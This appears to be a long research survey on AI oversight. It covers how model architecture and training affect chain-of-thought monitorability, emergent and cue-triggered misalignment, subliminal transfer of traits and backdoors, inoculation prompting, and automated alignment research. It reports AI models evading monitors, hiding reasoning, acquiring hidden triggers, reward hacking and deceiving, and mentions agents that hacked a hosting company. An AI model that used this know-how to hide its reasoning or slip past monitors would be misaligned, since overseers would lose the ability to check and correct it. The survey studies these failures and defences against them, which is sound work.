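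The main weakness of Redwood's measure is that it ignores most of what happens after the initial training. Reinforcement learning can make a chain of thought garbled or misleading without changing the depth, so two models with the same depth could differ completely in how much an overseer can learn from them. Sheffield and colleagues designed the measure this way because they wanted a number that people could settle before training. They also suspect that garbled text will be easier to fix in a low-depth model. A low-depth model could also learn bad habits from imitating a high-depth one, such as hiding messages in ordinary text, so Sheffield and colleagues want companies to disclose that kind of training.

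### DiffusionGemma

Google's DiffusionGemma shows how much the choice of readable points can matter. It starts with a block of random tokens, called a canvas, and revises them all together in up to 48 steps, rather than writing from left to right. Between steps, it passes along the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the tokens it predicts are likely. People can read the tokens directly, but reading the numbers takes some work.

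Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated its depth both ways and compared it with the Gemma 4 model on which it was based:

| Model | Upper bound on depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read what passes between steps | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they can't | 608,016 | 28.6 |

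The largest figure assumes all 48 steps, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make the figure about a third as large.

To find out which figure was fairer, the researchers limited the numbers passed between steps to a blend of the few most likely tokens. Keeping only tokens with a probability above 3% didn't lower the model's scores on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Even in the first steps, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled words at or near the same position in the final text, so the model was mostly passing along guesses about that text. This is good evidence for the lower figure, although the tokens that were kept retained their exact probabilities, and a model could in principle store some information in those.

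A second model could monitor DiffusionGemma about as well as it could monitor Gemma 4. But the tests needed several canvases of text, and DiffusionGemma finishes each canvas before starting the next, so part of its reasoning still ran from left to right. Within a canvas, it sometimes used steps that left no trace in the final text. Engels and colleagues asked it to continue a number sequence, writing "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It first wrote the 3, used it to work out later terms, and then replaced it with "Gold".

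Sheffield and colleagues still classify DiffusionGemma as a high-depth design. They welcome this kind of research but expect it to work less well on larger models, and doubt that it can fully replace a written chain of thought. Engels and colleagues agree that their result might not carry over to other models. DiffusionGemma's design pushes its internal numbers towards the ones that represent real tokens, and a different design or a lot of reinforcement learning could undo that. If a rule allowed exceptions based on such evidence, a company would have to repeat the study for each new model.

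### The dispute over Astra

At the start of September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, used recurrent depth, another name for looping. Fortune reported in *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) that the news alarmed AI safety experts. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, wrote that it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". His reaction appears in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong that collects responses to the news.

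Greenblatt understood that OpenAI seemed to be using only a little recurrence, but he feared it would be easy to add more, until the model did nearly all its reasoning out of sight. He had recently helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought, and he thought hidden reasoning would have greatly undermined their work.

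Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Several critics were relieved, including Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who called this great news but urged companies to go no further. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka pointed out that looping adds hidden computation before each token just as ordinary layers do, so a larger model could have the same effect.

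The layer count supports him. Sixty layers run twice allow the same number of hidden steps as 120 separate layers, far fewer than 600,000. But outsiders couldn't have worked this out from the word "looping". *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* relays the claim that OpenAI's approach resembled one in a 2025 paper by Geiping and colleagues. Sheffield and colleagues note that the same paper proposes a variant in which different loops share the results they store for each token. Depth in that variant grows with the length of the text, so a small change in what one loop can read from another can turn a mild design into an extreme one.

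Pachocki's statement was also less precise than it sounded, because a factor of two is a wide range. The most useful comparison would have been with the model that Astra replaced. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's earlier models may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor. They think even a doubling of depth equals years of ordinary growth.

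### Why Astra was harder to monitor

Astra did turn out to be harder to monitor, but OpenAI doesn't blame the architecture. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on September 3, reports tests in which a second model reads Astra's work and answers a question about it, such as whether a hint changed Astra's answer. OpenAI had introduced the test suite the previous December in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, defines the score as

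$$\text{score} = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

A monitor that catches 80% of the cases it should flag and clears 90% of the rest scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches every case but clears none, so it scores 0.

When the monitor could read only the chain of thought, Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. Much of the problem was that Astra often wrote very little or nothing, so the gap narrowed when it wrote more. A monitor given only Astra's actions and final answers did better than it had with Sol, but one given everything generally did worse. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to, though it didn't seem able to hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

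Astra had also become much better at controlling what its chain of thought contained. OpenAI told the models to follow rules in their chains of thought, such as avoiding certain words or alternating capital and lowercase letters. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When asked a question and told to think about something else, Astra described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. A model with that much control could more easily leave out whatever a monitor was looking for.

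Results from the UK AI Security Institute also suggested that when testers stopped Astra from writing any reasoning, the length of task it could complete had grown about tenfold, measured by how long a person would need. The institute warned that this figure could be too high if the test questions had appeared in Astra's training data.

OpenAI said it was "quite confident" that architectural changes had not caused the increase in control, and fairly confident that it had not significantly graded the chain of thought directly. The increase had built up during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor* questions whether greater intelligence can explain everything. The drop was larger than past trends suggested, and OpenAI's research in March had found that reinforcement learning reduced this kind of control. The obvious way to settle the matter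 would be an ablation in which OpenAI trains smaller models with and without looping, keeps everything else the same, and compares monitorability instead of accuracy.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined how design and training choices affect what a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control its chain of thought when it has one. Models that predicted text better after their initial training reasoned better without a chain of thought, as did models with some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training data written by other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but concludes that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

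The two OpenAI reports are compatible. In September the company ruled out architecture as the cause of Astra's greater control, and in November it found that architecture can affect unwritten reasoning. But the September report also found that control and unwritten reasoning tended to rise together, so the looping in Astra might still have contributed indirectly to its greater control.

The November result also complicates the component-based view. If better prediction improves unwritten reasoning, then an ordinary optimizer that lowers the loss might make a model slightly harder to monitor. The architecture limits this effect, because better training can help a model with 60 layers make fuller use of its 60 steps but can't add more steps.

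### Limits on depth and on measured monitorability

A rule could limit the architecture or set a minimum for measured monitorability. *Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* favors an architectural rule that bans a whole category. Every Transformer passes unreadable states from one layer to the next, but normally only language goes back to the first layer, and its rule would ban feeding back anything else. Such a ban would be easy to state, and a company couldn't weaken it by adding one loop at a time. Read literally, though, it would forbid running 60 layers twice but allow 120 separate layers, which can do just as much out of sight.

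A limit on depth treats those two designs alike. Any particular limit would be somewhat arbitrary, because monitoring presumably gets worse gradually as depth grows. Regulators would also have to settle how to calculate depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used a program that calculates an upper bound on it. They got a much lower figure for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, than for a comparable ordinary model, and concluded that such designs are probably shallower. But Engels and colleagues used the same program on two Gemma 4 models and got 21,235 for a mixture of experts and only 13,750 for a larger ordinary one. Because these are upper bounds, some of the difference may come from the calculation.

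Measured monitorability is closer to what overseers want to know, and it reflects rewards and training data as well as architecture. But a company can measure it only after paying for at least part of the training, by which point it has strong reasons to release the model. The scores also need careful reading. On a test of whether Astra asked for permission before acting, most of the monitor's apparent misses were disagreements between the monitor and the grader, or approvals that came later in the conversation.

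Astra's case suggests using both a depth limit before training and repeated monitorability tests during it. Astra might well have passed a depth limit that left room for ordinary growth, yet its monitorability still fell. Repeated tests would catch such losses. A model with extensive feedback could fail in the opposite way, passing monitoring tests at first and becoming unreadable after more reinforcement learning. A depth check would stop that design early. OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned, but the system card doesn't give the limit.

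### What companies could disclose

Much of the September argument was about facts that OpenAI knew and its critics didn't. Dean Ball, a policy writer, compared it to arguing on social media about a public company's finances instead of relying on audited accounts. He wanted independent experts to examine architectural decisions and report to the government and the public.

Sheffield and colleagues make a narrower proposal, that companies track and publish the depth of their models. A company could keep its architecture secret by stating the depth as a multiple of a well-known open model's depth, calculated in the same way. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 took this form, but GPT-4's architecture is also secret. Sheffield and colleagues consider the greatest depth a model reaches in use the most important figure, since some looped models can vary the number of loops from one token to the next.

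A depth figure would easily fit on the EU's confidential model documentation form, but it wouldn't show how the company decided which points were readable, so someone independent would have to check that decision. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Assessors with that kind of access could verify a depth figure without publishing the design.

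### The cost of staying readable

Companies have a reason to let models reason out of sight, because each token carries little information. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each choice conveys at most $\log_2 150{,}000 \approx 17$ bits. An internal state of 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each can hold 32,768 bits, nearly 2,000 times as much. Looped models can also learn to reason without training examples that spell out long chains of thought.

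It is unclear whether a model would make good use of all that room. Engels and colleagues agree that writing tokens discards a massive amount of information, but note that models learn to reason in language during their initial training and that this works very well. Getting a model to abandon language would probably take a lot of further training. In their own experiment, forcing DiffusionGemma's internal messages into a few likely tokens caused no measurable loss in performance. That is encouraging, but the model had never been under much pressure to use those messages for anything else.

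The loss of monitorability is clearer with Astra. Its chain of thought was much shorter than Sol's at the same medium setting, which saves computation but gives a monitor less to read. On several tests, Astra regained most of the lost monitorability when it reasoned for longer. A company could therefore recover some of it by paying for more tokens, without changing the architecture.

A company that accepts this disadvantage alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if both would prefer that every model stayed readable. Pachocki said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" (TNW, 2026). He has also called for mandatory safety standards, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, hoped the leading companies would jointly commit never to train a large recurrent model. Companies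 could agree on a shared limit on depth more easily if the gains from exceeding it were still small.

### Checking an architecture that an AI found

An automated search that rewards only accuracy does not penalise designs that feed internal states back, and may come to select for them. The search that produced Xu and colleagues' 105 attention designs began with DeltaNet, which normally carries an unreadable state from one token to the next. DeltaNet resembles the recurrent design with a depth of about 10,060, but Sheffield and colleagues count it as only a moderate increase in depth, because its state changes by a rule simple enough for a much shallower circuit to compute the same result in parallel.

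A modified version might lose this property. If a search added a nonlinear step to the state update, the parallel shortcut could disappear and the depth could grow with every token. Accuracy scores would not show this, so a reviewer would have to trace in the code where each internal state goes and check whether the shortcut still works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' program could help with a first estimate once someone had written the design in the software it accepts.

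Checking a design's depth takes far less work than explaining why the design is accurate. Xu and colleagues don't know exactly why sending information along several adjustable paths helped their five finalists, and a reviewer concerned with hidden reasoning wouldn't need to know either. The people running a search could build the check into it and discard any candidate above a chosen depth before training it.

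## Rewards, training data and low-level components

Reviewers can calculate an architecture's opaque serial depth before the model is trained. Rewards and datasets are harder to check in advance, because their effects depend on what the model learns from them, and the usual scores may not measure that. Someone could have predicted that rewarding GPT-4o for thumbs-up clicks would encourage flattery. But since 2025, researchers have found datasets whose effects hardly anyone would predict from reading them.

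### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small, specialized dataset. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was most pronounced in GPT-4o and an open coding model from the Qwen family.

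*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets used in the study. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers, but the users gave a legitimate reason for wanting them, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned, so Betley and colleagues suspected that the misalignment came from the bad intentions implied by the original answers rather than from the flawed code itself.

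In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a team at OpenAI got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Matching sets of good advice did not produce it. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice started its list with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, so a reviewer who skimmed the data could easily have missed the most harmful examples.

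The OpenAI team also used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers, and it became misaligned too. A reward is only one number per answer, so it contains far less information than a written example. The team took this as a sign that the model already contained something like a bad character, which the reward only had to bring out.

Training data can make a model misaligned even when the data isn't harmful. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on answers that expressed odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became somewhat misaligned. A control dataset of popular tastes had no such effect.

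To find out what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features that people can often interpret. They searched 2.1 million features and found the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment, the most powerful of which represented a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature sometimes signalled misalignment before the team's tests of the model's answers detected it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The web pages that most strongly matched these features were often stories about villains and domination.

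This tested explanation covers what changes inside the model, but not why flawed Python should strengthen a toxic persona. One proposal, surveyed in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), is that models learn to be bad in general more easily than they learn to be bad at one task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still called the question open. It also warns that the measured rates shift substantially when researchers re-score the same answers with a different judge or threshold.

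The effect may be more fragile than the early papers implied. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples seemed to fix a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of the quick improvement came from a difference in the length of the answers. Incidental features of a dataset can therefore mislead researchers about how to fix misalignment, as well as about the misalignment itself.

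### Misalignment that needs a cue

Developers rarely train on bad data alone, but Dubiński and colleagues showed that mixing in good data can hide the resulting misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as the original on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. But when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

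They found the same pattern with the insecure code from the original study:

| Model and training | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% good chat | Under 0.4% | Request to answer inside a Python template | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Under 2.1% | Same | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | Near 0% | Same | 0.41% |
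| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | Near 0% | Mention of preparing a class | 7.1% |

Wang and colleagues had reported that 200 good examples fully suppressed misalignment after training on insecure code. Here some misalignment remained after 10,000 good examples, though at a low rate of 0.41%. The result for code that users had requested is more awkward, because the original study used that dataset as one of its harmless controls. Training on it was still nearly harmless for GPT-4o, but GPT-4.1 learned something from it that the standard questions didn't reveal.

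Even a good description of the training data can make testing much more effective. A tester who knew that the data contained poisoned fish recipes would think to ask about fishing, which someone who saw only the finished model would have little reason to do.

### Subliminal learning

Reading the training data doesn't always show what a model will learn from it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that might refer to owls and fine-tuned a student, a second copy of the same model, on the numbers. The student became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. They called this subliminal learning, and found that teachers could also pass on misalignment, including through computer code or written reasoning.

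Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the animal experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* and extended it to actors and politicians. Each student trained on 10,000 filtered lists of numbers. A control student trained on lists from a model that wasn't told to love anything. In the most extreme case, a student whose teacher was told to love Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to distinguish the numbers of a teacher told to love pandas from the control teacher's. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

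The effect varied widely by model and animal. Ministral 8B showed almost none. One of the Qwen students became less likely to name elephants after training on numbers from a teacher that favored elephants, and the same reversal occurred with dogs and tigers.

The original study gave a theoretical reason to expect transfer when teacher and student start from the same weights. In simplified form, suppose that the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change $\delta$. For any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, its weights move by $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

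$$\delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top} J \delta\right) = \eta \,\|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap can't be negative, so the student moves either partly towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights from the teacher's, its outputs respond differently and the argument fails.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism in language models. They measured the average shift in the teacher's internal activity caused by an instruction to love an animal. When they removed that shift but kept the instruction, students trained on the teacher's numbers picked up almost none of the preference. When they added the shift to a model without the instruction, students trained on that model's numbers did pick it up. Preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes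 and frogs did not transfer, and adding the shift for those animals directly to a model didn't change its favourite animal either. The explanation that the shift transmits the preference survived several experiments that could have refuted it, though the shift didn't account for the whole effect.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes how much the effect depends on the set-up. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that reduces computation by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on, whose size is set by its rank. When the teacher model favored wolves, the student named wolves 9% of the time at rank 4, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256, compared with about 9% before training. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also mostly vanished when the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation,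 differed between training and testing.

But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer while training all the weights of a small model. They also found much weaker transfer between models that had different starting weights, training data or architectures. When teacher and student were built on the same model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference than any control student, and the typical gap between a student and its matched control was 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% of the students exceeded every control student, and the typical gap was less than one point.

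Tang and colleagues also kept only the frequencies of the teacher's numbers and drew new lists at random from them. In one family of small models, these lists still produced 40% to 92% of the effect. A careful reviewer might therefore notice that some numbers were slightly too common, but could not know that this pattern was connected to elephants.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports subliminal transfer of two traits more harmful than a love of elephants: a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, and a tendency to hack in an agent's tasks. The results were sensitive to the exact set-up. Rewards can carry traits too. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on the scores of an AI judge that had a hidden preference, and the model acquired the preference. When they removed only the difference between this judge's scores and those of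 another judge, the transfer stopped. They detected no transfer when they built a judge with the same preference on a different model or from different data.

These results are a reason to exempt training data from the component-based view. Two datasets that look equally harmless and serve the same purpose can carry different risks depending on which model wrote them. The risk seems greatest when a model trains on data from a closely related model, which is likely to happen often if AI systems design training data for their successors. A reviewer should at least know which model produced the data or the scores, and what instructions it had.

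### Inoculation prompting

Human researchers found inoculation prompting, a remedy for some of these problems, and two teams published it in October 2025. The developer keeps the bad answers in the training data but adds an instruction to produce them, then removes the instruction after training.

Tan and colleagues illustrated this with mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on them learned both habits. When every training example began with an instruction to always speak Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but answered new questions in English. They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including the insecure code and the odd tastes. The models still learned the narrow task but showed far less general misalignment.

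Another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on cheating in code, flattery, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. The method reduced the bad behaviour in all four cases. In the coding experiment, every training example was a cheat that worked only on the visible test, but with two of the four instructions tested, the model still wrote more correct programs after training than before.

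Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction accounts for the bad answers and makes them less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. They found some support for this. An instruction that described the flaws in the code protected the model, but one with very similar wording that didn't mention the flaws did not. In another experiment, they taught a model that a character called Alice always writes in capitals. Instructions that relied on this fact worked as inoculations only after the model had learned it.

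That is better evidence than Ioffe and Szegedy had for internal covariate shift, but it leaves a lot unexplained. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model that it writes insecure code could bring back the general misalignment, and they said some of these results "remain mysterious". In the flattery experiment, Wichers and colleagues told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct. When they changed only "behave" to "respond", the instruction lost much of its effect. Their useful rule of thumb, that the instructions that best provoke a behaviour before training also best protect against it, failed on a model that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions.

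Anthropic has nevertheless used the method in training production models, according to Dubiński and colleagues. Their experiments showed its main weakness, which is that a prompt resembling the training instruction can bring the unwanted behaviour back. They trained GPT-4.1 on innocuous answers that together matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same format as the training examples. Most models trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never did so. But when the researchers put that instruction back in the prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, triggered the behaviour in some models.

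A different inoculating instruction had fewer unwanted triggers. The problem was also smaller when a model trained on answers it had written itself, which is closer to how reinforcement learning works. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) later used an invented word in place of an ordinary instruction. This variant had a similar weakness, as the misalignment score rose from 0.21 to 0.51 when the system prompt mentioned a quarantine.

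Using the method may still have been reasonable, since it usually reduced misalignment overall. But the developers were trying to make a model safer, and they adopted a technique that was only partly explained and had a failure that ordinary tests don't show. If an AI system had found the technique, a rule requiring a tested explanation would have barred it. Applying that rule consistently would mean stricter requirements for methods that people find, too.

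### Optimizers and the solutions they reach

One argument for light treatment of optimizers and activation functions is that they contain very little. Lion applies the same few lines of arithmetic to every weight, whatever text the model is processing, so it has nowhere to store a preference for a particular subject. Most failures also show up in the loss. One direct test supports light treatment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule while fine-tuning on a narrow dataset that causes misalignment, looking for runs that fitted the data equally well but stayed better behaved in general. They found no strong examples. But they tested only one fine-tuning task, and a different schedule is a smaller change than a different optimizer.

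Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the choice of optimizer affects which solution a neural network reaches. The network's loss landscape has many low points, and optimizers that take different paths can reach different ones. If the landscape were a single bowl, every good optimizer would end up at the bottom, and only speed would matter.

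To illustrate this, they trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another. They compared plain gradient descent, AdamW and Shampoo, an optimizer that takes account of how changes to different weights interact, and tuned each one separately. The networks trained with Shampoo forgot the least about the earlier tasks and stored what they learned more compactly. In a related test, networks trained with Adam still forgot more than those trained with Shampoo, even when Adam's learning rate was lowered. This matters for safety if later training can erase a model's earlier training to refuse dangerous requests, but recognizing digits is a very different task from refusing such requests.

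Subliminal learning is a closer test. Blank and colleagues fine-tuned students on the same numbers with Adam and with plain gradient descent. Both groups of students reached a similarly low loss, but only those trained with Adam acquired the teacher's preference. Blank and colleagues traced the difference to a few weights in the LoRA add-on with very large gradients. Under plain gradient descent, these gradients dominated the updates and obscured the teacher's weak signal, while Adam scaled them down. Tang and colleagues dispute that an adaptive optimizer like Adam is necessary, because they got transfer with plain gradient descent at a much higher learning rate. Blank and colleagues had tried and failed to reproduce a similar result from another team.

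Either way, an engineer who compared the two optimizers by loss alone would not have known that a model trained with one of them had picked up a hidden trait. The trait came from the data, but the optimizer affected whether the model picked it up, so this is a real example of an interaction that makes components hard to sort one at a time.

The choice of optimizer may also affect how robust a model's safety training is. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that small disturbances, such as adding noise to the weights or rounding them to fewer bits, can weaken this training. They ended the training with a few steps of an optimizer that tries small random changes to the weights instead of calculating a gradient. This made the models more robust and kept them as safe as before. The researchers describe their work as the first to study how the optimizer affects the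 robustness of safety training.

There are few direct tests of whether low-level choices affect alignment, and the usual comparisons won't provide more. For example, the optimizer benchmark *OmniOpt* (2026) summarizes results on quality, running time, memory, stability, sensitivity to settings and generalization, but not on alignment.

### Batch normalization and adversarial inputs

The clearest case of a low-level component with a hidden cost involves batch normalization. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network give the wrong answer. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained the same image networks with and without batch normalization. These are the results for photographs of house numbers, averaged over five runs:

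| Test images | Accuracy without batch normalization | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.6% | 94.5% |
| With random noise | 83.6% | 78.1% |
| Altered by an attack that limits the change to each pixel | 27.1% | 10% |
| Altered by an attack that limits the total change | 22.0% | 1.6% |

An ordinary ablation study would have recorded only the gain of nearly two points. In networks trained on ImageNet, batch normalization also lowered accuracy under attack by about 9 to 11 points, although it helped some of them handle random noise better.

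Galloway and colleagues suggested that batch normalization reduces robustness because it discards information about how far apart the examples in a batch originally were, which makes it harder for the network to separate clear cases from doubtful ones. They also noted that Ioffe and Szegedy had recommended weakening other safeguards against overfitting, such as the penalty on large weights. Weakening these safeguards doesn't harm ordinary accuracy, but it can reduce robustness. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) accepted that batch normalization makes networks less robust and proposed a replacement.

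Engineers had been using batch normalization for four years by then. Attacking two networks and comparing the results revealed the problem. Knowing why batch normalization speeds up training might not have revealed it. The finding may not apply to language models, which normally use normalization that doesn't mix examples from a batch.

### Activation functions and kernels

Like optimizers, activation functions have little room for hidden content, and SwiGLU's known flaw caused a visible jump in the loss. A kernel is the low-level program that carries out an operation on a particular chip, such as multiplying two matrices. It should be the easiest component to check, because its output has a right answer. Engineers can run a slow, simple version on the same inputs and compare the results.

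Kernels still need some care. A faster one may save time by rounding more coarsely, which can weaken safety training even where accuracy barely changes. A kernel is also ordinary software, often long, and an AI system that writes one to pass a speed test might skip part of the calculation. Testing the kernel on fresh inputs of many shapes and sizes should catch most such shortcuts, and this doesn't require a theory of why a correct kernel is fast.

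### What each component needs

The table applies the three sorting questions to each kind of component. The third column gives the reason to believe the hidden change can happen. Every entry in the last two columns is a judgement, because no experiment can settle how much evidence is enough.

| Component | What it could change unseen | Basis | Adequate evidence | Account needed before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
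| Reward | Honesty, flattery, general character | Experiments | Runs with and without it; tests for whatever behaviour it might favour by mistake | Tested explanation of what earns a high score |
| Training data | General character, hidden preferences, behaviour that needs a cue | Experiments | Matched control data; tests with cues taken from the data; a record of which model wrote it | Tested explanation of which examples change behaviour |
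| Alignment trick, such as inoculation prompting | Behaviour when a prompt resembles the training prompts | Experiments | Tests with the training prompt, its near variants and its opposite, on several models | Tested explanation of when it fails |
| Architecture with feedback or memory | How much reasoning overseers can read | Calculation, with some experiments | A limit on depth before training; monitorability tests during it | Description of every unreadable path; tested explanation of what a memory stores |
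| Optimizer and fine-tuning settings | Whether traits in the data take hold; how well safety training lasts | A few experiments, mostly on small models | Comparison of behaviour as well as loss | Description; a rationale as well if used in safety training |
| Normalization | Resistance to adversarial inputs | Experiments on image networks | Attacks on networks with and without it | Description |
| Activation function | Possibly robustness | Judgement | Long runs at the intended size and precision; a check on robustness | Description |
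| Kernel | Rounding that weakens safety training; skipped calculations | Judgement | Comparison with a slow reference version on fresh inputs; safety tests after any loss of precision | Description, with readable code |

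## Whether explanations of AI-found designs can be obtained and checked

Requiring a tested explanation for rewards, training data and alignment tricks helps only if people can get true explanations with the resources they have. The closest thing to a trial of such a requirement took place at Anthropic, where AI agents invented training methods to make other models safer and had to write up each method for human readers before using it.

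### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave automated alignment researchers ten known faults to fix, one at a time. For each fault, they picked a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) that clearly had it. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a method, train the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and send the result to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their findings on a forum. They could not copy answers from themselves or from any larger model, so any improvement had to come from the method.

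Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. For benchmark $b$, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalizes a method that neglects one benchmark. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on another would score only 20%, although the ordinary average is about 60%. These are the best results that Chen and colleagues report:

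| Failure | Behaviour the agents tried to stop | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something it has shown it believes is false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
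| Social bias | Letting someone's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

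For every fault, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size. Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered a great deal. When another team of agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap there, but it closed only 2% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third.

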